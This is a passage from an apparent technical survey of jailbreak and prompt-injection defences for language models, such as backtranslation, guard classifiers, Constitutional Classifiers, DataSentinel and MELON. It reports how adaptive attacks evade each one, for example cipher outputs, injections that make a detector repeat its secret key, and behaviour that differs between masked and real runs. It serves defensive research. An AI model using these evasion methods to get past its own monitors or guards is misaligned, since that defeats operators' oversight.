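PAIR needs only to send prompts and read replies, so it can attack a system with any number of hidden stages. Wang and colleagues ran it twice for each defence, once with an unaware attacker who developed prompts against the undefended model and once with an aware attacker who developed them against the defended model. Each cell below gives the defence success rate against the unaware attacker, then the aware one.

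| Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Response checking | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 76% → 2% | 80% → 4% | 32% → 6% | 94% → 56% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% → 82% | 90% → 54% | 82% → 68% | 98% → 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 70% → 28% | 78% → 64% | 66% → 46% | 88% → 76% |

On Vicuna, the number of requests that got through backtranslation rose from 3 to 22 out of 50. The attacker never wrote to B or saw S′, so indirect influence was enough to seriously weaken the defence. Some of the increase may come from repeated attempts rather than skilful steering, since the aware attacker could try many prompts on the defended system. An operator whose users can also retry would face the same problem.

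Even so, backtranslation kept far more protection on Vicuna than the defences that rewrite the input. Against the aware attacker, paraphrasing had a defence success rate of 4% and SmoothLLM 2%, no better than the undefended model's 8%. The attack succeeded 44% of the time against backtranslation, compared with 92% against the undefended model.

The evidence from the other two models is weaker. On GPT-3.5, backtranslation beat paraphrasing by 76% to 64% against the aware attacker, but that difference is only six requests and could be chance. On Llama-2, the fall from 98% to 94% is only two requests, although backtranslation's lead over paraphrasing is large.

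Backtranslation stopped about half of the attacks that would have succeeded on Vicuna without the defense, five-eighths on GPT-3.5 and five-sixths on Llama-2. The same model, B, reconstructed the requests in all three cases, so the difference probably comes mainly from how reliably each target refuses a plain harmful request. Wang and colleagues note that Vicuna has relatively weak safety training.

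Distance from the attacker does not explain backtranslation's success either. Response checking also reads only the answer, yet on Vicuna it scored 32% against the unaware attacker, compared with backtranslation's 94%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the task each method gives the model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests, which is a separate skill from rating text for harm. Vicuna and Llama-2 were poor at rating and labeled most harmless answers unethical or illegal. To avoid blocking those answers, Wang and colleagues had to set response checking to withhold only answers rated 10, the top rating, on these models, compared with 5 or more on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore gives the fairer comparison, and there response checking fell from 66% to 46% and backtranslation from 88% to 76%.

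They also tested a defence that places one fixed example of a refusal before each prompt. On Vicuna, its success rate fell from 70% to 12% once PAIR had access to the defended system. Backtranslation did much better there, even though the attacker can influence S′ but not the fixed example. On GPT-3.5, the fixed example did slightly better than backtranslation, at 80% against 76%.

### Limits of the test

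The aware attacker could try only 60 prompts per request at most, because PAIR ran 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, whereas the strongest attack on paraphrasing in the Gemini tests used 1,080 queries. The 56% on Vicuna is therefore better read as an upper limit on backtranslation's protection than as an estimate of it.

PAIR also attacked the system as a black box, but everything in the Vicuna pipeline is available to download. An attacker could therefore run a private copy, read S′ after every attempt and see which step had blocked the answer. The fixed refusal message hides this information only from attackers without a copy.

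Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test white-box attacks designed to defeat the defence. GCG and AutoDAN search for prompts that make a chosen output more probable, and that probability is hard to define for a system with several stages. An evaluator could work backwards, as Jain and colleagues did with a paraphraser, and first look for a harmful answer that passes the check, then for a prompt that makes M give it. GCG already searches for prompts that produce a chosen opening, but finding one that produces a complete chosen answer would be much harder.

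They also acknowledge a gap with encoded text. If a prompt gets M to answer in a cipher, B may be unable to read the answer and may infer a harmless-looking request. The attacker can decode the answer later, and so avoids the usual trade-off between keeping the answer useful and hiding its purpose from B. M must be able to write in the cipher, so more capable models may be more exposed.

The likelihood filter needs its own test because it releases answers when the system has the least confidence in its reconstruction of the request. S′ leaves out the attacker's instructions about style and format, so an answer that follows unusual instructions may fit S′ badly. A few surprising words make little difference. If the opening word of a harmful answer had a probability of one in a million given S′, it would lower the average log-probability of a 150-token answer by only 0.09. But an odd style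 throughout the answer could lower the probability of every token and push the average below −2.0.

Against the unaware attacker on Vicuna, defence success was 94% both without the filter and with the threshold at −2.0. It fell to 90% with a threshold of −1.0, which releases more answers untested. None of these attacks was designed to trigger the filter, so an evaluator should run one that is and record how many harmful answers the filter releases untested. The filter cannot explain the 12 requests that got through on GPT-3.5, because that system did not have one. An operator worried about the filter could remove it, which lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.23 points in the Vicuna test.

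### Later evaluations

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested a version of backtranslation on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and ran the attacks against the defended systems. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security.) Average attack success fell from 26.5% to 4.6% on the six models they accessed through an online interface, and from 37.9% to 10.3% on the five they ran themselves.

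On the six online models, accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell by 78.5 percentage points, from 89.2% to 10.7%, but refusals rose by only 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues' algorithm could not produce this pattern because it returns either M's original answer or a refusal, so it can't lose many more correct answers than it adds refusals.

Hong and colleagues' settings allow their version to return the model's response to the transformed prompt, which would explain the loss. An answer that just names option B, for example, does not contain enough information to reconstruct the question. Returning that response would also explain how the defence turned safe answers into harmful ones in 2.7% of cases on the models they ran themselves. The low attack success is also hard to interpret, because a response to the wrong question is usually harmless. Some attacks also had small budgets.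 GPTFuzzer, the most successful attack on those five models when they had no defence, could make only ten queries per request.

The name "backtranslation" has also caused confusion. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 49 models, cites Wang and colleagues but describes their defence as translating content across languages. That is closer to the term's meaning in machine translation, but it would be another way of rewriting the attacker's prompt rather than reconstructing it from the model's response. Anyone who relies on a benchmark figure for backtranslation should check which algorithm the benchmark ran.

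Newer results for self-evaluation are mixed. In *SoK* (2026), a different survey, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17.8% with a defence called Self Eval, ranging from 0% to 44% over nine attacks. The average was 20.0% with SmoothLLM and 6.4% with Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt.

### Other ways to infer intent

Some later defences infer the request from the prompt instead of the model's answer. In *SAID* (2025), the model extracts the core requests from the prompt, then tries to answer each one with a safety prefix attached. If it refuses any of them, the system rejects the prompt. *SAID* keeps backtranslation's refusal test, but the step that infers the request now takes the attacker's words as input. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains a model to infer the intention behind an instruction before it answers, which exposes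 the inference to the attacker's text in the same way.

SENTINEL, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, compares the prompt with the answer. It divides both into short overlapping passages and represents the meaning of each numerically. It then gives the passages weights, p for the prompt and q for the answer, by minimising

pᵀD_xy q − α(pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q)

Here D_xy holds the distances in meaning between prompt passages and answer passages, D_xx and D_yy hold the distances within each text, and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term favours passages that match across the two texts. The other terms reward variety, so that the weight does not all go to one passage. SENTINEL discards low-weight text, which should include most of the disguise, and scores the rest by how closely the model's internal activity on it resembles its activity on harmful requests.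 It repeats the check while the model is writing and stops the answer if the score is too high.

On Vicuna-7B, SENTINEL cut PAIR's success rate from 67.3% to 7.3% and GCG's from 81.7% to 6.0%. On safe questions that sound harmful, it raised the refusal rate from 5.3% to 20.8%.

Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with full access to the target model. It optimised a suffix so that the important words in the request would receive low weights. One version also pushed the model towards a compliant opening, and the other pushed it towards the harmful content as well. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-7B with SENTINEL in place.

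| Starting attack | Not adapted | Adapted, compliant opening only | Adapted, harmful content as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| AutoDAN | 2.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

When the attack aimed only for a compliant opening, it hid the request, but the answers often drifted off topic or became gibberish. When it also aimed for the harmful content, SENTINEL identified the important words almost perfectly. Backtranslation relies on this trade-off, which is the best evidence here that an attacker cannot easily hide the purpose of an answer and still get a useful one.

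However, the attack may have been weak. Both adapted versions of GCG did worse than the original, which an attacker could have used instead. The attack also gave fixed, equal weight to its two goals, and a fixed weighting had already weakened Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector. More importantly, Chen and colleagues aimed the attack at the step that selects the important words. SENTINEL uses the harmfulness score to decide whether to stop an answer, and the attack did not try to lower that score.

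## Guard models on prompts and responses

Backtranslation uses the main model's own refusals to judge an answer. Operators more often add a guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts or responses and blocks those it scores as unsafe. The guard model is the detector d in the earlier notation. An operator can add a guard to almost any model without retraining it.

### Perplexity filters

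The simplest guard assumes that attacks look odd. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. For a prompt X of n tokens, the log perplexity is

log PPL(X) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and the filter blocks X if this exceeds a threshold T. Ordinary prose scores low, because each word is fairly probable given the words before it. A GCG suffix scores high.

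The average can hide a short suffix in a long prompt. If a 100-token request averages 3 and the 20-token suffix after it averages 9, the whole prompt averages 4, which may well be below T. A windowed filter averages each run of ten tokens separately and blocks the prompt if any run's average is too high. In this example, it would find a run that averages about 9.

Jain and colleagues set T at the highest score of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so that the filters responded only to what the attack had added. The windowed filter caught every GCG suffix on all five models they tested, and the whole-prompt version missed 1% on one model. They then adapted GCG to aim for low perplexity as well as a compliant answer:

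L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_PPL

With α at 0.1, almost all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Raising α further made the suffixes useless as jailbreaks. Cutting the suffix length from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's resistance to the weakness of the text optimisers then available. Their caution was justified, because the adaptive attacks in the Purple Problem tests usually got past such a filter. Attacks written in fluent language don't need to be adapted to evade it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against a mixture of optimised suffixes, fixed templates and prompts written by language models. A perplexity filter reduced attack success by only 19.2% on average,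 the least of the four prompt guards they compared.

The windowed filter also blocks legitimate users. It flagged 9% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions on average, and 15% when Vicuna supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead, or using the flags to find malicious users.

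### Small classifiers that read the prompt

A trained classifier can catch fluent attacks too, if they resemble attacks in its training data. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small BERT-family models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google keeps the design of its commercial product, Model Armor, private.

Nasr and colleagues tested all four against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for AI agents. A language model rewrote each injection using the detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback, with up to 800 queries per injection. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

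| Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack but failed in most scenarios against the adaptive attack. It was still the most resistant of the four, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks.

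Many of the successful injections read like routine office text and present the harmful step as company procedure. Whether such an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and neither is visible in the wording. A detector strict enough to block these messages would also block real notes from colleagues. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can fool an image classifier and its detector together, and an attacker can likewise fool both a guard model and the model it protects.

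The detectors raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46. That increase matters little to somebody running an automated search, but it may stop a person who pastes in a known attack and gives up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose, and Luo and Han's results support them. PromptGuard and a larger guard, WildGuard, both reading the prompt, together cut the success of attacks not designed to evade guards by 86.7%, with no measurable delay.

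### When the guard is weaker than the model

A prompt guard must also be able to decode anything the main model can. Operators want guards to be cheap to run, so the guard is usually much smaller than the main model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can let harmful prompts past the guard.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The solution to the standard puzzle is the result of squaring a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

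The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. To write the prompt, the attacker uses a language model, which normally makes a random choice at each word, and replaces those random choices with the digits of the puzzle. The prompt reads like any other the model might have written. A main model that runs for long enough can recover the digits, open the puzzle and follow the instruction. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than the main model can tell these prompts from harmless ones.

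A related theorem covers filters that edit the prompt, such as paraphrasers. It applies whenever text can be watermarked so that the mark survives the edits the filter may make.

Ball and colleagues built the main model specifically for their proof, and they concede that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore shows that no small prompt filter works for every possible model, but it does not settle whether a particular filter works for a particular model. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. A milder version of the problem needs no cryptography, since a large model may follow instructions in a cipher or a rare language that a small guard cannot read.

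The theorem on output filters is stronger in one way, because it holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the main model. However, it assumes that the filter cannot compute whether an output is harmful. That might be true of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients, but it fits weapons instructions poorly, since a specialist can recognise those on reading them.

An operator could use a guard as capable as the main model, but then might as well use the guard's model for the work, and would still have to make sure the guard was safe. Another option, which the theorems do not cover, is to give the guard access to the main model's hidden layers while it runs, since the main model will already have done the decoding.

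### Reading the response

An output guard is designed to read the answer as the model's own text, written plainly. But an attacker can influence that text indirectly and can ask for it in a particular form. The 2024 paper on the PRP attack showed that responses can carry text that misleads an output guard.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with an input classifier on the prompt and an output classifier on the response. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response once the estimate crosses a threshold. The researchers anticipated coded responses, so they also trained the input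 classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show such answers, but the investigators found that the classifier had worked and a software error in the pipeline around it had been releasing up to 128 more tokens after an answer was flagged.

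The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways attackers then got round this design. Some scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long text, so the input classifier had nothing to flag. Others got the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so the answer meant nothing without the prompt. Such disguises make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The wide gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker who kept looking could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

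Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. The table compares it with the older design and with two successors that use less compute. A jailbreak is counted as serious if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost relative to the older design | Real traffic refused |
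|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer serious jailbreaks per query, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, and the chance of seeing two or fewer by luck is roughly one in five. The reductions in cost and refusals are much more certain.

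No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version may therefore also have universal jailbreaks that participants did not find.

Reading the prompt also exposes the guard to the attacker's own words, which may influence its verdict. To avoid this, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) has its guard read the response in a fresh context, without the prompt. This guard is harder for an attacker to manipulate but cannot interpret a coded answer. An operator could run both kinds, although Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone.

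### How much a second guard adds

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the holes of one slice sit over the solid parts of the next. How well this works depends on where the holes are. For two guards A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A missed)

If guards A and B each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That rises to 5% if B misses half of the attacks that A misses, and to 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks, in which case B adds no protection.

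Luo and Han's measurements allow a rough check. As output guards, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. With independent errors, the two together would have left 33.0% × 29.2%, or 9.6%, of the original success, a reduction of about 90%. The measured reduction was 83.7%. So WildGuard, which lets through 29% of successful attacks in general, let through about half of those that had already beaten Llama Guard. With four output guards the shortfall is larger. Independence predicts a reduction of 97%, and they measured 87.6%. (These are averages over several attacks, so the predictions are approximate.)

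Guards that read different things may overlap less in what they catch. The final Anthropic system includes a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the values in the main model's hidden layers. The main model has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and a separate guard model agreed less in their scores than two separate guard models did. Combining the probe with a guard model worked better than combining two guard models.

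All these figures describe fixed collections of attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that every guard misses, and such inputs may exist even if the guards rarely missed the same old attacks. In 2025 an attack called STACK reached 71% success against a layered pipeline that had held static attacks to 0%. Nasr and colleagues likewise got past several detectors at once.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each distinct attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the operator suspends accounts after ten blocked attempts, each account has just under a 10% chance of success, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to make 200 attempts. Such limits can protect more than another guard would, at least where accounts are hard to get.

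Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Bayoumi and colleagues tested how much this matters on their own defence, which marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the same model check its own answer. On a sample of 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of prompts succeeded on 11. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded on about 69. An attacker allowed up to ten attempts without seeing any replies succeeded on 41, and one who could read the replies succeeded on 48. Most of the attacker's gain came from repetition, so hiding the reason for a refusal would do little to protect this system.

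On the full set of 300 requests, the adaptive attacker raised the success rate from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Without any defence, the adaptive attacker's success rates were 74.3% and 47.7%, so the layers helped. The two models' results differ partly because each model checks its own answers, and a model that is poor at recognising harm is less effective as a guard.

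The output check provided most of the benefit on Qwen. Against fixed prompts, marking the message as data let through 20.3% of attacks. Adding the reminder reduced this to 18.3%, and adding the output check reduced it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that the two input measures fail on largely the same requests because both depend on the model obeying an added instruction. Under adaptive attack, 73% of the requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap is only moderately greater than chance.

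The layers also made the models refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64, so an operator might keep the check and drop some of the input measures.

### Guards that wait for another guard

A second guard reduces the miss rate only if it can block an attack by itself. To save computation, designers sometimes run the second guard only on inputs that the first has already flagged. An attacker then needs to evade only one of the two guards.

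In Bayoumi and colleagues' first design, a classifier scored each prompt, and the system applied its defences only to prompts the classifier considered risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then removed the classifier and applied the defences to every prompt.

Anthropic's final system keeps the two-stage arrangement but makes the first stage deliberately oversensitive. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. Flagged exchanges get a second check instead of a refusal, so the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Anything it fails to flag still passes without that second check.

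JBShield is a guard that uses the main model's hidden layers to compute two scores, one for how closely a prompt resembles harmful requests and one for how closely it resembles jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its designers reported that no adaptive attack succeeded in some settings. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, adapted GCG to lower the harmfulness score and weaken the model's tendency to refuse. They did not try to lower the jailbreak score, which stayed above its threshold for every suffix they made. The attack still succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

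They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Models have a "refusal direction" in their hidden layers, along which prompts they will refuse differ from prompts they will answer. RTV measures how closely the hidden values align with it at three layers and the last five tokens, giving a list f of 15 numbers. It compares f with the average μ for known prompts using the Mahalanobis distance

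d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where Σ records how the 15 numbers normally vary together. A small deviation counts for a lot in a number that hardly ever varies. RTV computes this distance for harmless prompts and again for plainly harmful ones, and flags anything far from both. Plainly harmful requests pass, since the model can refuse those itself.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal prompts, RTV caught all 164 suffixes that Derya and Sunar had made to attack JBShield. When they then attacked RTV with full knowledge of it, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps. Their explanation is that the changes that stop the model from refusing also move f away from the harmless pattern.

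The 7% figure is probably too low. Derya and Sunar tried five weights on evasion to balance it against jailbreaking, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better. Most searches also used all 600 of their allowed steps. More seriously, the figure covers only suffixes. RTV detected just 58% of the fluent prompts that PAIR generates, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. All the tests used one model.

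### Guards that learn from live traffic

A fixed guard falls behind as attackers invent new methods, so some operators retrain their guards on the attacks they missed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that does this at the security company Sangfor. Retraining the guard against a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

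Staff report new jailbreak methods, but the system searches customers' traffic for new kinds of harmful content. It represents each conversation numerically and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It then groups the most unusual conversations by similarity and sends any group of 30 or more to a security team. If the team confirms a new kind of harm, language models use the group's conversations as patterns for about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless.

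Anyone who can send traffic to the guard therefore has indirect influence over its next version. An attacker could send 30 similar conversations on an unusual but legitimate subject, worded to look dangerous, hoping the guard learns to block the subject for everybody. They could also submit many odd but harmless groups of conversations to occupy the reviewers while a real attack goes unnoticed. These risks are inferred from how the data flows, and Ming and colleagues' design limits them. The attacker's text serves as a pattern rather than as the bulk of the training data, and a person has to approve each group. But people spend so little time on each threat that an attacker would try to exploit the approval step.

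## Defences that rely on a secret

An attacker can often get past a guard model by trying different wordings until one works. Some designers have tried to prevent this by making the check depend on something the attacker doesn't know, such as a random word or a hidden second task.

### Secret keys and secret designs

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence may depend on keeping a key secret but not on keeping its design secret. A key is a random value that the defender can replace instantly at any time. The design is how the system works, such as the wording of its instructions or the kind of test it runs on incoming data, and replacing it after a leak may take months.

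Secret designs do leak. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* notes that in 2023 people extracted the full hidden instructions of Snapchat's My AI and of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including Bing Chat's codename, "Sydney". An attacker may also guess a design, because there are a limited number of sensible ways to build a check.

An attacker cannot feasibly guess a good key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying a trillion keys per second, an attacker would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average, which is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender.

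This calculation applies only if the attacker has to find the key. Some encryption schemes have failed because an attacker could get the key's owner to decrypt messages the attacker chose. The attacker could then read the contents without learning the key, so a longer key would not have helped. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, cite such failures as a precedent for the failure of known-answer detection.

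### Asking a model to repeat a hidden word

Known-answer detection checks data for prompt injections before the main model reads it. The defender draws a random key k, tells a separate detection model to repeat k once while ignoring the text that follows, and then appends the data x. If s(k) is the instruction and g the detection model, the rule is

flag x if k does not appear in g(s(k) + x)

The model should repeat the word when the data is harmless, because there is no competing instruction, but an injection should distract it. The method therefore relies on the model's weakness to injections to detect them, and it assumes that any injection able to take over the main model will also disrupt the hidden test.

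*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method the most effective of the existing detectors against an attack that combined several known tricks. It was less reliable against simpler attacks, because some injections did not override the instruction to repeat the key.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to fix this by making the detection model easier to hijack. Their training alternates between two steps. First, GCG searches for a string that makes an injection succeed against the main model while the detection model still repeats the key. Then the detection model is updated to minimise

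−ℓ(k, g(s(k) + x_c)) + β · ℓ(k, g(s(k) + x_t))

where x_c is data with an injection, x_t is clean data, β balances the two terms, and ℓ is small when the model is likely to output k. The first term teaches the model to lose the key when there is an injection, and the second teaches it to repeat the key when there isn't one.

In tests on seven language tasks, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of optimised attacks. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key, and noted that cryptographers make the same assumption.

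The key itself is strong enough to resist guessing. Seven random letters give 26⁷, or about 8 billion, possible keys. If the defender draws a new one for every check, a million guesses have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including the correct one. A fixed word would be much weaker. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used the word "HELLO" when it ran known-answer detection as a baseline, and an attacker who knew this could tell the model to print it.

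### Passing the test without knowing the word

The attacker can't choose k, but the detection model's output depends on x as well as k. An injection that makes the model print some fixed text will fail the test, because that text is very unlikely to contain k. But an injection that makes the model copy k from its own instructions will pass whatever k is. The attacker doesn't need to see k to do this, because k is in the same prompt as the attacker's text.

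Choudhary and colleagues divide the detector's misses into two kinds:

P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the probability that the model ignores the injection and repeats the key as instructed, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows an injection written to make it repeat the key. DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the model more likely to follow injected text, but this also raises ε₂.

One hand-written injection behaves differently depending on whether a known-answer test comes before it. If so, it tells the detection model to return the secret key, and otherwise it tells the main model to carry out the attacker's task. Across 500 random keys, DataSentinel's detection model returned the key 94.8% of the time, along with a marker word that showed it was following the injected text.

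In full attacks, DataSentinel detected at most 13% of injections for six of the seven attacker tasks, and only about 1.5% for one of them. It detected 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which had featured in its training. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the main model and sentiment analysis as the attacker's task, the attack scored 93.8% without the detector and 88.8% with it. The attacker needed no search and no access to either model's parameters, but controlled all of the data, with no genuine text around the injection.

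DataSentinel's training produced a usable detector with almost no false alarms, but only against attackers who don't take the test into account. Choudhary and colleagues, however, report that the training made the detector worse. When the attacker's task was spam detection, the untrained model missed 4.8% of their attacks and the trained one missed 95%. This comparison is unfair because the untrained model also flagged between 79% and 100% of clean inputs, depending on the task, so it caught the attacks largely by rejecting almost everything. Liu and colleagues had measured at most 10% false alarms for ordinary known-answer detection, so the two set-ups must have differed.

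Nasr and colleagues beat DataSentinel another way. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that would make the main model classify spam when the user had asked for sentiment analysis, or the reverse. The text bypassed the defence in every case, and the main model's accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80% in both directions, about the same as with no defence. In their example, the injected text redefines the task, treating sentiment as one clue to whether a message is spam. It doesn't tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which may be why it didn't disrupt the hidden test.

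Some attacks get past DataSentinel without being adapted to it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SpanGuard*, tested it on AgentDojo against six fixed attacks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. DataSentinel reduced the average attack success rate only from 30.8% to 17.3%. For the attack that had worked best with no defence, the rate fell from 66.7% to 51.4%. This may be partly because DataSentinel was trained on standard language tasks rather than on the emails and tool results that an agent reads.

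Hiding the wording of the detection instruction would not solve the problem. Choudhary and colleagues point out that a test with a predetermined answer always differs from a real task, whose answer depends on the data, and an attacker can exploit that difference without knowing the exact wording. Training on their attack would cover only some of the many ways to phrase it. They conclude that the detection model should not follow injected text at all. It would then be an ordinary classifier that did not need the key.

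### Running the agent a second time

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for injections by examining an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text hidden in the page makes the agent email a stranger. Because the email has little to do with the user's request, the agent would probably send it even if the user had asked for something else.

Whenever the agent is about to act, MELON runs it a second time on the same retrieved data, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON records every tool call the agent proposes in this masked run, such as sending an email or making a payment. If a call in the real run closely resembles a recorded one, MELON stops the agent. It compares each new call with all the masked calls recorded so far, because a hijacked agent may finish some of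 the user's task before turning to the attacker's.

With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Zhu and colleagues traced all nine false alarms to requests such as "do everything on my to-do list at this address", where the user had told the agent to obey outside text. They regard such requests as real security risks.

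MELON relies on injected text having the same effect in both the real run and the masked run, which can fail even when the attacker doesn't intend it. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had evaded MELON. In ten of them, the retrieved data already contained some of the information the attacker's task required. The real run used that information, while the masked run made tool calls to fetch it again, so the calls didn't match. Another 48 succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON missed these because it checks only tool calls.

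An attacker can also make the runs differ on purpose. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, their automated search reached 76% success with no information about the defence. It found injections that triggered the harmful tool calls only in the real run. When the search was given the paper and the implementation, it soon found text that caused no harmful tool calls whenever the agent was summarising, and success rose to 95%.

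Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical bound for a version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores:

P(miss) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

Here θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity between the two runs when there is an injection. With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral tasks, the bound is about 0.03%. But the bound holds only if μ is above θ, and μ depends on the attacker's text. If the attacker writes an injection that can detect most neutral tasks and lowers μ to 0.2, the measured average will nearly always fall below the threshold, and adding more neutral tasks will make a miss more likely. SmoothLLM's majority vote has the same weakness.

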